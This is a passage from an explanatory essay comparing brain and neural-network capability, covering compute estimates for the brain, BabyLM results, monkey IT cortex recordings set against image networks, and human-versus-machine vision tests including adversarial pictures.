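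There may be no correct share. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even "at least a millionth" would be unjustified, because although a horse and a wheelbarrow both carry loads, the horse's legs have no separate load-carrying portion for the wheelbarrow to replace. The same would be true of the visual cortex if it uses the same neurons to label objects, judge distance and follow movement.

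The estimate depends as much on the choice of program as on the share of the brain it is matched with. CoAtNet-7, the classifier that the LessWrong post matched with V1, needs 2.6 × 10¹² operations per image, 2,600 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. The post assumed that V1 has 280 million neurons, 0.3% of the brain's total, so ten images a second would scale up to about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. This falls in Carlsmith's middle range only because two differences offset each other. CoAtNet-7 needs 26 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2 does after the middle correction, which raises the estimate, but the post equates it with 0.3% of the brain rather than 0.01% to 0.1%, which lowers it. CoAtNet-7 makes fewer mistakes than EfficientNet-B2, but neither estimate shows which of the two, if either, matches V1. Using a network that also locates each object in the image would raise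 the estimate again, since Carlsmith found that a good one needs about 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2.

### The retina, speech and translation

The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method decades earlier, starting from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system, though it isn't part of the cortex, and its output leaves through a single nerve, the optic nerve.

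According to Carlsmith, Moravec treated the retina as detecting edges and motion. Robot vision programs needed about 100 calculations for each detection. With a million fibres in the optic nerve and ten detections a second for each fibre, the retina's work comes to 10⁶ × 100 × 10, or 10⁹ calculations a second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of weight would give 10¹² to 10¹³.

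Neuroscientists have since found that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and reduces its signals during rapid eye movements. Baccus and colleagues therefore built a network to predict how the retina's output cells, called ganglion cells, fire in response to natural scenes. Its input is a patch of 50 by 50 pixels at 40 time points. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, the first layer takes 187 million operations, the second about 10 million and the last about 11,000. The network runs 100 times a second, so it uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict one cell.

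Modeling more cells adds little computation, because they can share the first two layers. Baccus estimated that 2,500 cells would require 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. Carlsmith estimates 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million cells, which is 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. A different network, fitted to monkey cells, gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Scaling the two models up to the whole brain gives estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

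Some of the increase must come from the harder goal, since reproducing a cell's exact firing takes more computation than finding edges. But some of it probably reflects how researchers built the networks. Running EfficientNet-B2 ten times a second to identify what is in a much larger image takes about half the computation of predicting one retinal cell's firing from a 50-by-50 patch, yet the retina's task seems unlikely to be the harder of the two.

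The retina is still useful for testing whether networks match brain tissue, because researchers can record its output and compare it directly with a network's. A real cell never responds to the same scene in exactly the same way twice. The network's predictions correlated with a cell's responses 85% to 90% as well as those responses correlated with one another. Baccus expected most specialists to accept a model as complete if it reached 100% for every cell and also reproduced the way cells fire together. His group had not yet tested whether the network reproduced this joint firing, or tried dim light and sudden changes in brightness. He also warned that a model could keep a high average score despite a serious failure, such as missing a tiger in the bushes.

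In 2019, the researcher Eric Drexler used two AI language systems to estimate how much computation the brain does. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe some recordings as accurately as people using about 10⁹ FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that this task uses at least 0.1% of the brain, so the whole brain would need no more than 10¹² FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate a sentence a second, and assuming a share of 1% gave 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith lists these figures but did not check them. Like the estimates for vision, they depend on a guess about how much of the brain each task uses. Translation is an even worse fit for a single region, because many people with healthy language areas can't translate.

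### Energy

The LessWrong post also compared power consumption. V1 is about 1% of the brain by volume and runs on about 0.18 watts. CoAtNet-7 would need about 13 watts to classify ten images a second on hardware that does 2 × 10¹² operations per joule. On these numbers, V1 is about 70 times as energy-efficient, and it does more than classify images.

The result reverses with a different network, EfficientNet-B2, which would need only 0.005 watts on the same hardware, about one thirty-sixth of what V1 uses. A real machine would use more, since it also needs energy for memory and while idle, and V1 is only the first stage of object recognition in the brain. The comparison can't show whether the brain or the computer recognises objects more efficiently until someone establishes which network does the same job as V1.

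The brain has a clearer advantage in learning. The post estimates that training CoAtNet-7 took 2 × 10²³ operations, which would use about 28,000 kilowatt-hours at the same efficiency. V1 uses about 32 kilowatt-hours in the first 20 years of a person's life. This comparison leaves out evolution, which gave V1 much of its structure before birth. It also leaves out that a trained network can be copied using almost no energy, while each child has to learn anew.

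### Learning from as much text as a child

The difference in learning data is larger still. Somebody who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10 billion words, while large language models learn from trillions. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child needs fewer than 100 million words and that large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

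Millidge made a similar calculation for sight and estimated that a person sees 2.5 billion images in a lifetime at 60 frames a second. But 2.5 billion is the number of seconds in 80 years, so the total should be about 150 billion. This changes Millidge's conclusion that people see too few images by the standards of machine learning, because Stable Diffusion learned from about 2 billion pictures and a person sees 75 times as many frames. Most frames are nearly identical to the one before, so the true advantage is much smaller. Language is still the only area where people clearly learn from far less data.

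Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has tested how well a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on a maximum of either 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is correct, as in "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

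*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best entry of the first three years scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and the combined judgement of 20 adults reaches 96%. Children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. The models do considerably worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. On a test of these, a small model trained on 10 million words scored 65% and hardly beat guessing on how to form questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

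Making training more like childhood hasn't helped much. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that some entrants in the 2025 BabyLM competition let their models learn by interacting with a second model, but none beat the best text-only entries. Others added pictures, but none beat the organisers' own baselines. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training on transcripts of adults talking to children rather than on Wikipedia articles. They take this as a sign that models and children learn in different ways.

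The most successful entries learn by filling in missing words, which makes them less like a listener because they can see the words after the gap. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner trained on 10 million words as a model of this kind that changes which words are hidden as training proceeds. The best model that reads strictly from left to right scored only 75% on BLiMP, even with 100 million words.

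Results from 2026 show no sign of the gap closing. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries limited to 10 million words, as of 8 September. They scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, below the record of 81%. The lower scores may not mean that models got worse, because the ranking now averages nine measures and the rules allow only about ten passes through the text, which were unlimited when the record was set in 2024. The same ten entries scored 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5%. Among entries allowed 100 million words, the best English BLiMP score in May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

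Ten passes through 100 million words means a billion words of reading, so even the stricter rules are generous to the models. But the models use far less computation than a brain. Training GPT-2 Small, one of the organisers' baselines, on a billion words takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does that many in 17 minutes. Choshen and colleagues also think entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child has available. BabyLM therefore shows that small models learn less from a child's share of text than children do, but not how much a system with a brain's computing power could learn from it.

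Needing a lot of text to learn doesn't count against a model's skill once it is trained. A person who needed 1,000 lessons to learn chess may still beat one who needed ten. Learning from little text is a separate ability, and people are still much better at it than models.

### What the estimates can bound

If a program did everything a brain region does, the computing power it used would be enough to match the region, though a more efficient program might need less. The functional method hasn't established even this upper limit for any region of cortex, because each of the programs above does only part of what a region does.

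Carlsmith puts more trust in an estimate based on the brain's activity. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 pulses per second, and 1 to 100 operations should be enough to model the effect of each pulse. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The energy needed to erase information suggests an upper limit. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could do at most about 10²² ordinary operations per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the whole brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

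Counting components can also give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a computer chip with 20 billion transistors that switch about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count each switch as one operation and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way, especially if the brain uses many unreliable neurons to do what one reliable part could do.

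With those cautions, the estimates suggest that computing power is no obstacle to matching a single region. The language network is about 1% of the brain by volume, so its share of the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be around 10¹³, which ordinary hardware can supply. Kimi K2 uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations for each word or piece of a word, which is less than 10¹² FLOP/s at the speed of conversation.

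But estimates of size, computation or running energy don't measure how well a network uses its computing power. They are the same before and after training, even though the untrained network has random weights and can't tell one object from another.

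## Recordings from visual cortex set against network activity

Researchers can assess how well a network uses its computing power by comparing what a linear readout extracts from the network's activity with what one extracts from the activity of a brain region. The best-known work of this kind, from James DiCarlo's group at MIT, uses the IT cortex of monkeys. It tests core object recognition, the ability to name the category of an object seen in a single brief glance. A glance is a natural unit of vision because the eyes usually jump to a new point every 200 to 250 milliseconds.

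### Eighty sites against eighty features

Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, compared IT cortex with three of the best image networks of the time. They made 1,960 pictures from 3D models of 49 objects, seven each of animals, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each object appeared in 40 pictures, each time at a random position, size and angle and against a new background. The backgrounds were mostly unrelated to the objects, so they rarely helped identify them. Simple models of V1 and V2 scored close to chance on these pictures, which shows that edges and textures alone weren't enough for the task.

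Two macaques saw each picture for 100 milliseconds while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT cortex and 128 in V4, the stage before it. The researchers counted the electrical pulses at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and averaged the counts over 47 showings. These were multi-unit recordings, in which one electrode picks up several neighbouring neurons. The team also separated the pulses of single neurons and used the 40 most reliable neurons from each area, with six showings of each picture.

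Two of the networks, AlexNet (2012) and one by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2013), had each set a record in the ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. The third, HMO, came from DiCarlo's own group. Cadieu and colleagues took the activity of a layer near each network's output. This gave them 4,096 numbers, which they call features, per picture for AlexNet and for Zeiler and Fergus's network, and 1,250 for HMO.

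Comparing a network's 4,096 exact features with 168 noisy recording sites would be unfair. The electrodes sampled a tiny part of IT cortex, and some of the noise came from the experiment itself, such as electrodes shifting slightly over days of recording. Cadieu and colleagues therefore used only 80 sites and 80 features. They also added random noise to the features, matching the amount left in the recordings after averaging. Stronger responses got more noise, because a neuron's pulse count varies more when its average is higher. In a check on the IT data, this artificial noise lowered scores more than real noise did, so the correction probably penalised the networks too heavily.

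To keep a powerful readout from flattering a poor representation, Cadieu and colleagues tested each one with a whole range of readouts, from simple to complicated, a method they call kernel analysis. For each category, the readout is a function f that predicts a picture's label y from its representation x, using how close x is to the representations of other pictures. The fitting procedure looks for the f that minimises

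Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty for complicated functions. A large λ keeps f close to a linear readout, while a small λ allows it to fit individual pictures closely. Complexity is 1/λ. Precision is 1 minus the normalised squared error on pictures left out of the fitting, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good representation reaches high precision at low complexity, which also means a category can be learned from it with few examples.

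The best network reached a precision above 0.5 with all its features and no added noise, but no network exceeded 0.35 with 80 noisy features. On these equal terms, Zeiler and Fergus's network matched the IT multi-unit sites at every level of complexity, and the other two fell short. Zeiler and Fergus's network did better than the single neurons from IT cortex, AlexNet did slightly better, and HMO did worse. All three networks outperformed V4. The multi-unit result held for samples of 10 to 160 sites, and the representations ranked in much the same order with an ordinary linear readout.

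The win over single neurons is weaker evidence than it looks, because multi-unit sites also beat single neurons. Per site, they were about five times as good as the full set of 160 isolated neurons. Cadieu and colleagues suggest that pooling neighbouring neurons averages out noise and details that don't matter for the category. But those details may matter for other tasks, such as telling similar objects apart or judging the shape of a surface, which a test with seven broad categories doesn't measure.

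### From the sample to the whole region

Comparing 80 sites with 80 features shows how informative each one is on average, but not how much the whole region or network can do. About 10 million neurons carry signals out of IT cortex. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) estimated how many of these neurons a linear readout would need to recognise objects as accurately as a person.

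The study used 5,760 pictures of 64 objects in 64 tests. Some tests asked for a broad category, such as "car", and others for one particular car or face. The objects had a fixed size and angle in the easiest pictures and varied widely in the hardest. The study measured accuracy as d′, which corrects for a tendency to favour one answer. It equals Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. In a choice between two answers, a d′ of 0.5 corresponds to 60% correct and a d′ of 2 to 84%. The 104 people tested averaged 3.46 on broad categories, 1.49 on cars and 0.50 on faces.

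Majaj and colleagues then trained linear readouts on monkey recordings, apparently from the same two animals as in the 2014 study, with the same 168 and 128 sites. Once a readout used about 100 IT sites, its pattern of scores across the tests was as close to the human average as a typical person's. No V4 readout matched people this well. V4 readouts beat people on some tests with fixed views but did badly when the views varied, and adding more sites didn't fix the mismatch. V4 therefore has plenty of information about objects, but not in a form that is easy to use when the object moves or turns. The networks that beat V4 in 2014 did so on a task better suited to a later stage of visual processing.

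With 128 IT sites, the readout matched the human pattern but was less accurate overall. Majaj and colleagues extrapolated that about 529 sites would reach human accuracy if each response was averaged over many showings. A person sees the picture only once, and a single response is so noisy that reaching the same accuracy would take about 60 times as many sites. Using single neurons instead of multi-unit sites doubles the number, for a total of roughly 60,000 neurons (529 × 60 × 2). The readout would also need about 40 training pictures per object.

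The estimate of 60,000 neurons is a long extrapolation from 168 sites. It could be too low if errors tend to occur in many neurons at once, because averaging over more neurons would then help less. Even so, 60,000 is less than 1% of the neurons that carry signals out of IT cortex, so the true number could be much higher without exceeding the number available.

The estimate changes what the 2014 match implies. In that study's supporting data, people who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds named the category correctly 85% of the time. A network with all its features and no added noise scored 77%. The true gap was probably larger, because the network's readout had trained on correct labels for 80% of the pictures and the people had not. If IT cortex as a whole can support human accuracy, it was still ahead of the 2014 networks on this task, even though 80 of its sites did no better than 80 network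 features. Its advantage would come from having far more neurons.

IT cortex may hold more information than people use. Majaj and colleagues extrapolated that a readout from more than 60,000 neurons would be more accurate than a person. Either noise shared between neurons prevents this, or the rest of the brain doesn't use all the information in IT cortex, as seems to happen with V1 in mice.

Matching the noise also removed one of the networks' real advantages, which is that they give the same answer to the same picture every time. Some of the noise in the recordings came from the equipment, but some is part of how neurons work, and the brain has to cope with it whenever we look at something. Adding noise makes sense when comparing the quality of two representations, but a contest between a working network and a working brain region should use the network without added noise.

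### How far the monkeys and pictures limit the result

The monkeys were rewarded just for keeping their eyes on a dot while the pictures went by, so IT cortex might have held more information if they had also had to recognise the objects. This now looks like a minor problem. Kar et al. (2019), also from DiCarlo's group, recorded from monkeys both while they chose between objects and while they only watched. During passive viewing, a readout reached the animals' level of accuracy on 92% to 98% of the pictures, much the same as during the task.

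The pictures are a more serious limitation. They show one rigid object against an unrelated background, with nothing in front of it and no changes in lighting. In real scenes, objects overlap, animals bend, and the surroundings often help identify an object, since a blurred shape on a desk is more likely to be a computer mouse than a potato. Cadieu and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. The 2014 result therefore doesn't extend to ordinary scenes, where either the network or the cortex might gain more from context or lose more from clutter.

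The networks and the monkeys also differed greatly in their prior experience. AlexNet was trained on about 15 million labelled photographs, while the monkeys had seen few if any real planes or cars. A linear readout could still identify these categories from activity in the monkeys' IT cortex. Majaj and colleagues take this as a sign that IT cortex provides general-purpose descriptions of shape, to which people attach words. A representation that works for objects the animal has never seen is arguably a greater achievement than one trained on similar labels.

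Monkey IT cortex is also only a stand-in for human IT cortex. Its activity predicts which tests people find hard when recognising objects at a glance, so it is a reasonable stand-in for that ability, but it may be a poor one for categories that depend on culture or language. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which monkeys learned to separate indoor from outdoor scenes and large from small objects, and could apply the rules to new pictures. They failed to do this for objects from Eastern and Western cultures, which people can tell apart. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while people behaved more like networks trained to match images with language. A network that matches monkey IT cortex might therefore still lack something that human visual judgements depend on, though the missing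 part may come from outside the visual cortex.

IT cortex also does more than categorize objects. Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025), in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, point out that it is critical for several kinds of object memory and that learning can change its activity. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, used a model of such changes in single neurons to predict how people's object recognition shifts with visual experience, even when nobody tells them the right answers. The 2014 comparison could not test this kind of learning because the networks' weights were fixed by the time of the test.

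### Equal scores from different representations

Although the networks matched IT cortex in accuracy on the same pictures, Zeiler and Fergus's network failed to predict more than 40% of the variation in IT responses that a perfect model could have predicted. V4 predicted IT activity about as well as the networks did, though it was much worse at separating the categories. How well a representation predicts a region's activity can therefore differ from how useful it is for separating categories.

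In a more recent example, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared selections of units from an image-processing transformer that differed in their internal organisation, one continuous and the other divided into clusters. Decoding-based scores were high for both and statistically indistinguishable. This is a problem for using a readout to argue that a network is a good model of the brain. It doesn't affect claims about skill alone, because a network can separate objects as well as IT cortex does but in a different way.

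The differences show up in behaviour. In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (2018), Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues collected about a million choices from 1,472 people and five monkeys. On each trial, a picture of one of 24 objects appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the person or monkey then chose between that object and another. The researchers trained readouts on several networks to do the same task.

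When results were averaged over many pictures of each object, the networks tended to confuse the same pairs of objects as people did, such as camels and dogs. By this measure, the networks resembled people at least as closely as monkeys did.

The resemblance broke down for individual pictures. Rajalingham and colleagues measured how much harder or easier each of 240 pictures was than others of the same object. After correction for noise, the scores of a separate group of people correlated with the main human results at 0.96, those of the monkeys at 0.77 and those of Inception-v3, the most human-like network, at 0.62. Squaring these correlations shows that the monkeys' scores explain about 59% of the predictable human pattern and the network's about 38%.

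Retraining the network on similar pictures didn't close the gap, and neither did blurring its input to imitate the eye. The size, position, angle and contrast of the object explained only about 10% of the differences between the networks and people. Networks with very different designs also differed from people on many of the same pictures, so the differences weren't random quirks of one network.

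These results mean that people and a network can have the same average accuracy even when one does much better than the other on some pictures. They don't show that the networks were worse than people overall.

### Hard pictures take longer

Kar et al. looked for pictures that monkeys could recognise and AlexNet could not. They tested 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including photographs and pictures with parts of the object hidden or missing. On 266 of them, which they called challenge images, the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's. On another 149, the control images, the monkeys and AlexNet both did well.

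The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys and trained a separate readout for every 10 milliseconds of activity. For each picture, they noted when the readout became as accurate as the monkeys. This typically happened 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge image appeared. The readouts eventually matched the monkeys' accuracy on about 91% of the challenge images.

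IT neurons began to respond to both kinds of picture at the same time, to within a fraction of a millisecond, so a slow start didn't cause the delay. Adjusting the pictures to have similar brightness and contrast still left a delay of about 24 milliseconds. Monkeys that hadn't been trained on the task showed a similar delay.

Kar et al. think that the extra time goes to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back within an area or from later areas to earlier ones. AlexNet, which has no such loops, predicted 44% of the predictable variation in IT activity between 90 and 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared, but less than 20% later, when the answers to the challenge images emerged. In another experiment, they showed a scrambled picture immediately after the test image, which is thought to interrupt looping signals. This hurt recognition of the challenge images more than recognition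 of the control images when the test image was shown for 34 to 167 milliseconds. The difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds.

The late answers are hard to explain without further processing, though none of this proves that loops are responsible. Some of that processing may take place outside IT cortex. Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent pathways between the prefrontal and inferior temporal cortex*, argue that loops between IT cortex and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, are critical for core object recognition. If so, a recording from IT cortex partly reflects prefrontal processing, and a network that falls short of the recording may be falling short of what the two regions do together.

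The timing also matters for the 2014 comparison, which averaged activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds. For hard pictures, the answer typically forms after more than half of that window has passed. A readout trained on early activity also worked poorly on late activity, so averaging the two may have made IT cortex look less capable than it was. Majaj and colleagues had found that dividing the same window into shorter steps didn't improve the match with the human pattern, but they averaged over many pictures. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) compares a linear readout of the 70-to-170-millisecond average with small recurrent networks that receive the IT activity step by step.

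The count of 266 challenge images isn't a fair score for AlexNet, because Kar et al. chose images on which the monkeys did better. They had no matching category for images that AlexNet recognised and the monkeys missed. However, the monkeys and people also did better than AlexNet on average across all 1,320 images, so the selection doesn't fully explain their advantage.

Deeper networks were already failing on fewer images by the time the study came out. A loop that runs several times does much the same as several extra layers, so a deeper network can partly make up for having no loops. By the same standard, four networks with more than 20 layers left between 81 and 121 challenge images, compared with AlexNet's 266. For the images they still got wrong, the answer took even longer to emerge in IT cortex, which suggests that the deeper networks had caught up on the moderately hard images first.

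### Newer networks and the language areas

Nobody seems to have repeated the noise-matched comparison of 2014 with networks from 2025 or 2026. A current network would probably outperform the same recordings, since one network from 2013 already matched them and later ones have solved many more of the hard pictures. But a larger margin over recordings from 80 sites in two monkeys would add little. A better test would use many more neurons, follow their activity over time and include cluttered scenes. Recordings from tens of thousands of neurons at once already exist for mice, but Kar et al. had 424 sites, and Majaj and colleagues estimated that 60,000 neurons would be needed. A newer network that labels pictures better also may not have a more brain-like representation, as the title of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) suggests.

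A comparable test for language would be harder to set up. No animal can stand in for people, so researchers depend on patients who have electrodes in the brain for medical reasons, or on MRI scans, which blur together the activity of many neurons. Matching a model's features to either signal would need a different noise correction from the one Cadieu and colleagues used.

Researchers would also have to decide what to read out. For IT cortex, object category is an obvious but narrow choice. For the language network, the choice depends on what its task is, which is unsettled, and reading out the next word would favour the language models. The monkey recordings are therefore evidence about networks and one part of the visual cortex, and give no reason to expect the same result in the language areas.

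## Vision tests of people and models

Behavioural tests avoid some of the limits of electrode recordings. Researchers can test people instead of monkeys, and they can use all of a network's units without adding noise. But a person's answer depends on more than the visual cortex, so vision scientists often control how long people see each picture.

### A glance and a mask

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) used a typical design. Each participant sat in a dark room and saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, immediately followed by a patch of random noise called a mask. The participant then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog or airplane.

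An ordinary image network passes a picture through its layers once, but a person who keeps looking can move their eyes, and signals have time to loop back from later visual areas to earlier ones. The tests therefore show each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which is too short for most people to look at a second part of it. A mask of noise then cuts short the activity in V1, which work on iconic memory showed would otherwise outlast the picture.

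The 200-millisecond limit only approximates a single pass. In Kar et al.'s experiment, masks stopped having an extra effect on hard pictures somewhere between 167 and 267 milliseconds, so 200 milliseconds probably leaves time for some recurrent processing. The method also excludes much of what people use their eyes for, such as searching a scene or following a moving object. It is a reasonable test of the ventral visual stream, but a network that beats people on it has beaten them only when they get a brief glance, which is well short of normal seeing.

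### ImageNet with better labels

The most famous comparison of people and networks, on ImageNet, had no such time limit. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and claims that networks had outperformed people on it first appeared in early 2015. These claims were hard to judge because each photograph has only one official label. A photograph of a desk may also show a screen and a coffee mug, and one with a bride and groom in the foreground is labeled "picket fence".

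The usual remedy was to allow five guesses per photograph, which is too generous. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a network that can't tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct. Carlsmith's statement that EfficientNet-B2 was about as accurate as a person relied on a five-guess score.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on a fairer comparison of people and models, published as *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Three of them checked 182,597 answers that 72 networks gave for 40,683 photographs, and accepted every answer that fitted the picture. About 18% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct answer. Five of the researchers then studied the categories, using a 400-page guide and advice from a dog-show judge, and labelled 2,000 photographs over 28 days. Half of these photographs came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set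 that some of the same researchers had helped to collect in nearly the same way.

On ImageNet, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. On ImageNetV2, every person scored within about one percentage point of their ImageNet score, while the network fell to 89.6%, even though it had trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. The people's lead was clearer for the 590 categories of inanimate objects. The best person got more than 99% of these right on both tests, while the best network got 95% on ImageNet and 89% on ImageNetV2.

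People made most of their errors on animals, especially the 118 breeds of dog. Most people never learn to tell that many breeds apart, so a network's success with them depends at least as much on training on those breeds as on visual ability. The five labellers were also unusually motivated, since they were testing their own method. An untrained person would do much worse, mainly because they wouldn't know which categories exist.

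*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the networks' drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to its larger share of pictures with several correct answers. When only one label per picture counts as correct, the drop is 11 to 14 points. Shankar and colleagues had already accepted every correct answer, and the networks they tested still lost 5 to 8 points, so labels seem to explain only part of the drop.

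ImageNet is now a poor test of whether people or models are better at classifying pictures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) estimates that about 20% of the labels in the test set are wrong, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) notes that some of the pictures have no correct label. The best people and networks mislabel only a few percent of pictures, so label errors on this scale matter more than the difference between people and networks.

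### Distorted pictures

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on pictures with 12 kinds of distortion, including noise and low contrast. The networks did as well as people or better on clean pictures but fell behind as the distortions got stronger. Training a network on one kind of noise made it better than people at that kind but hardly helped with the others. This was good evidence that the networks relied on details of their training pictures that people don't need.

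The gap between people and networks had largely closed by 2021. Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, collecting 85,120 human answers. The sets covered the original 12 distortions plus sketches, silhouettes, outlines, pictures repainted in an artistic style, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The best networks beat people on most of the sets. One transformer trained on 14 million pictures had a higher average than people across all 17.

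The amount of training data made the biggest difference, and fairly standard designs did well after training on 300 million to 940 million pictures. Collections that large may contain many sketches and blurry photographs, which weakens the result a little. It is unclear whether the networks became better at handling unfamiliar kinds of images or had already trained on images like those in the test.

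*LAION-C* (2025) uses stranger distortions, intended for networks trained on pictures from the web. Three of the six break the pictures into mosaic tiles, cut them with vertical lines or scramble them with digital glitches. On these, the best networks did about as well as the best human observer, though people still beat most networks on the mosaics and glitches. The other three cover parts of the picture with stickers or geometric shapes, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern, and on these the best network was far ahead. Since the best networks did this well on such strange distortions, familiarity is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

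### Unusual angles

ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, contains photographs of household objects seen from unusual angles or in unexpected rooms. Its creators allow it to be used only for testing networks, not for tuning them. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 ObjectNet pictures in those categories. The best networks of 2019 scored 40 to 45 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet.

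*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises ObjectNet for showing networks whole cluttered scenes when it was supposed to measure recognition of a single object. A network that answers "table" for a teapot on a table has picked the wrong object, but it may have recognised the table correctly. Networks do better when the pictures are cropped to the object, though *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) still considers ObjectNet a hard test for them.

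OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 network that learned from pictures and their captions, scored about 76% on ImageNet, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet itself. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72% and the older network scored 33%. The large drop seen in 2019 therefore came mostly from how those networks had learned, rather than from a general limit on what networks can recognise. It is less clear how the newer scores compare with human vision, because *Contemplating real-world object classification* listed measuring human performance on ObjectNet as future work.

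### Pictures made to fool networks

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. The attacker uses the network's weights to calculate which way to nudge each pixel. This nearly always works on an ordinary network, which may then classify a panda as a gibbon with high confidence.

Training on such pictures makes a network harder to fool, but Geirhos and colleagues tested five of these networks and found that the more of this training a network had, the worse it performed on randomly distorted pictures. Turning the picture by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%. The networks did rely more on shape than on texture, as people do.

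Adversarial pictures also mislead people to some extent. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues used a group of networks to make adversarial pictures, then flashed them to people for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a mask. The changes pushed people's answers towards the wrong category. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of a picture, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two of its 256 brightness levels.

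These effects are small compared with what the same changes do to a network. But nobody can read the weights of a person's visual cortex and calculate the most damaging change, so attackers have to use one designed for a network and hope that it also works on people. Guy Gaziv and colleagues, in DiCarlo's group, showed in 2023 that the choice of network matters a great deal. Using networks with adversarial training, they found fairly small changes that often altered what people saw. People are probably much more robust than ordinary networks, but some of their apparent advantage comes from being harder to attack.

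### Eye tests for language models

The task in all these contests is to name an object. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words, can also take tests that doctors use to find out which part of a patient's vision has failed.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave 51 tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leading models of late 2024. The models had to judge whether two lines had the same length or slant, match abstract shapes, or identify an object from fragments of its outline, among other tasks. Most of the pictures came from paper test booklets or from a program that drew new ones, so the models could not have seen them in training.

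Doctors count a deficit as clinically significant when a patient scores more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy people. GPT-4o and Claude each had such deficits on 18 of the 50 tests with suitable human data, and Gemini had them on 16. If scores follow a bell curve, a healthy person would score that low by chance on about one test in 50.

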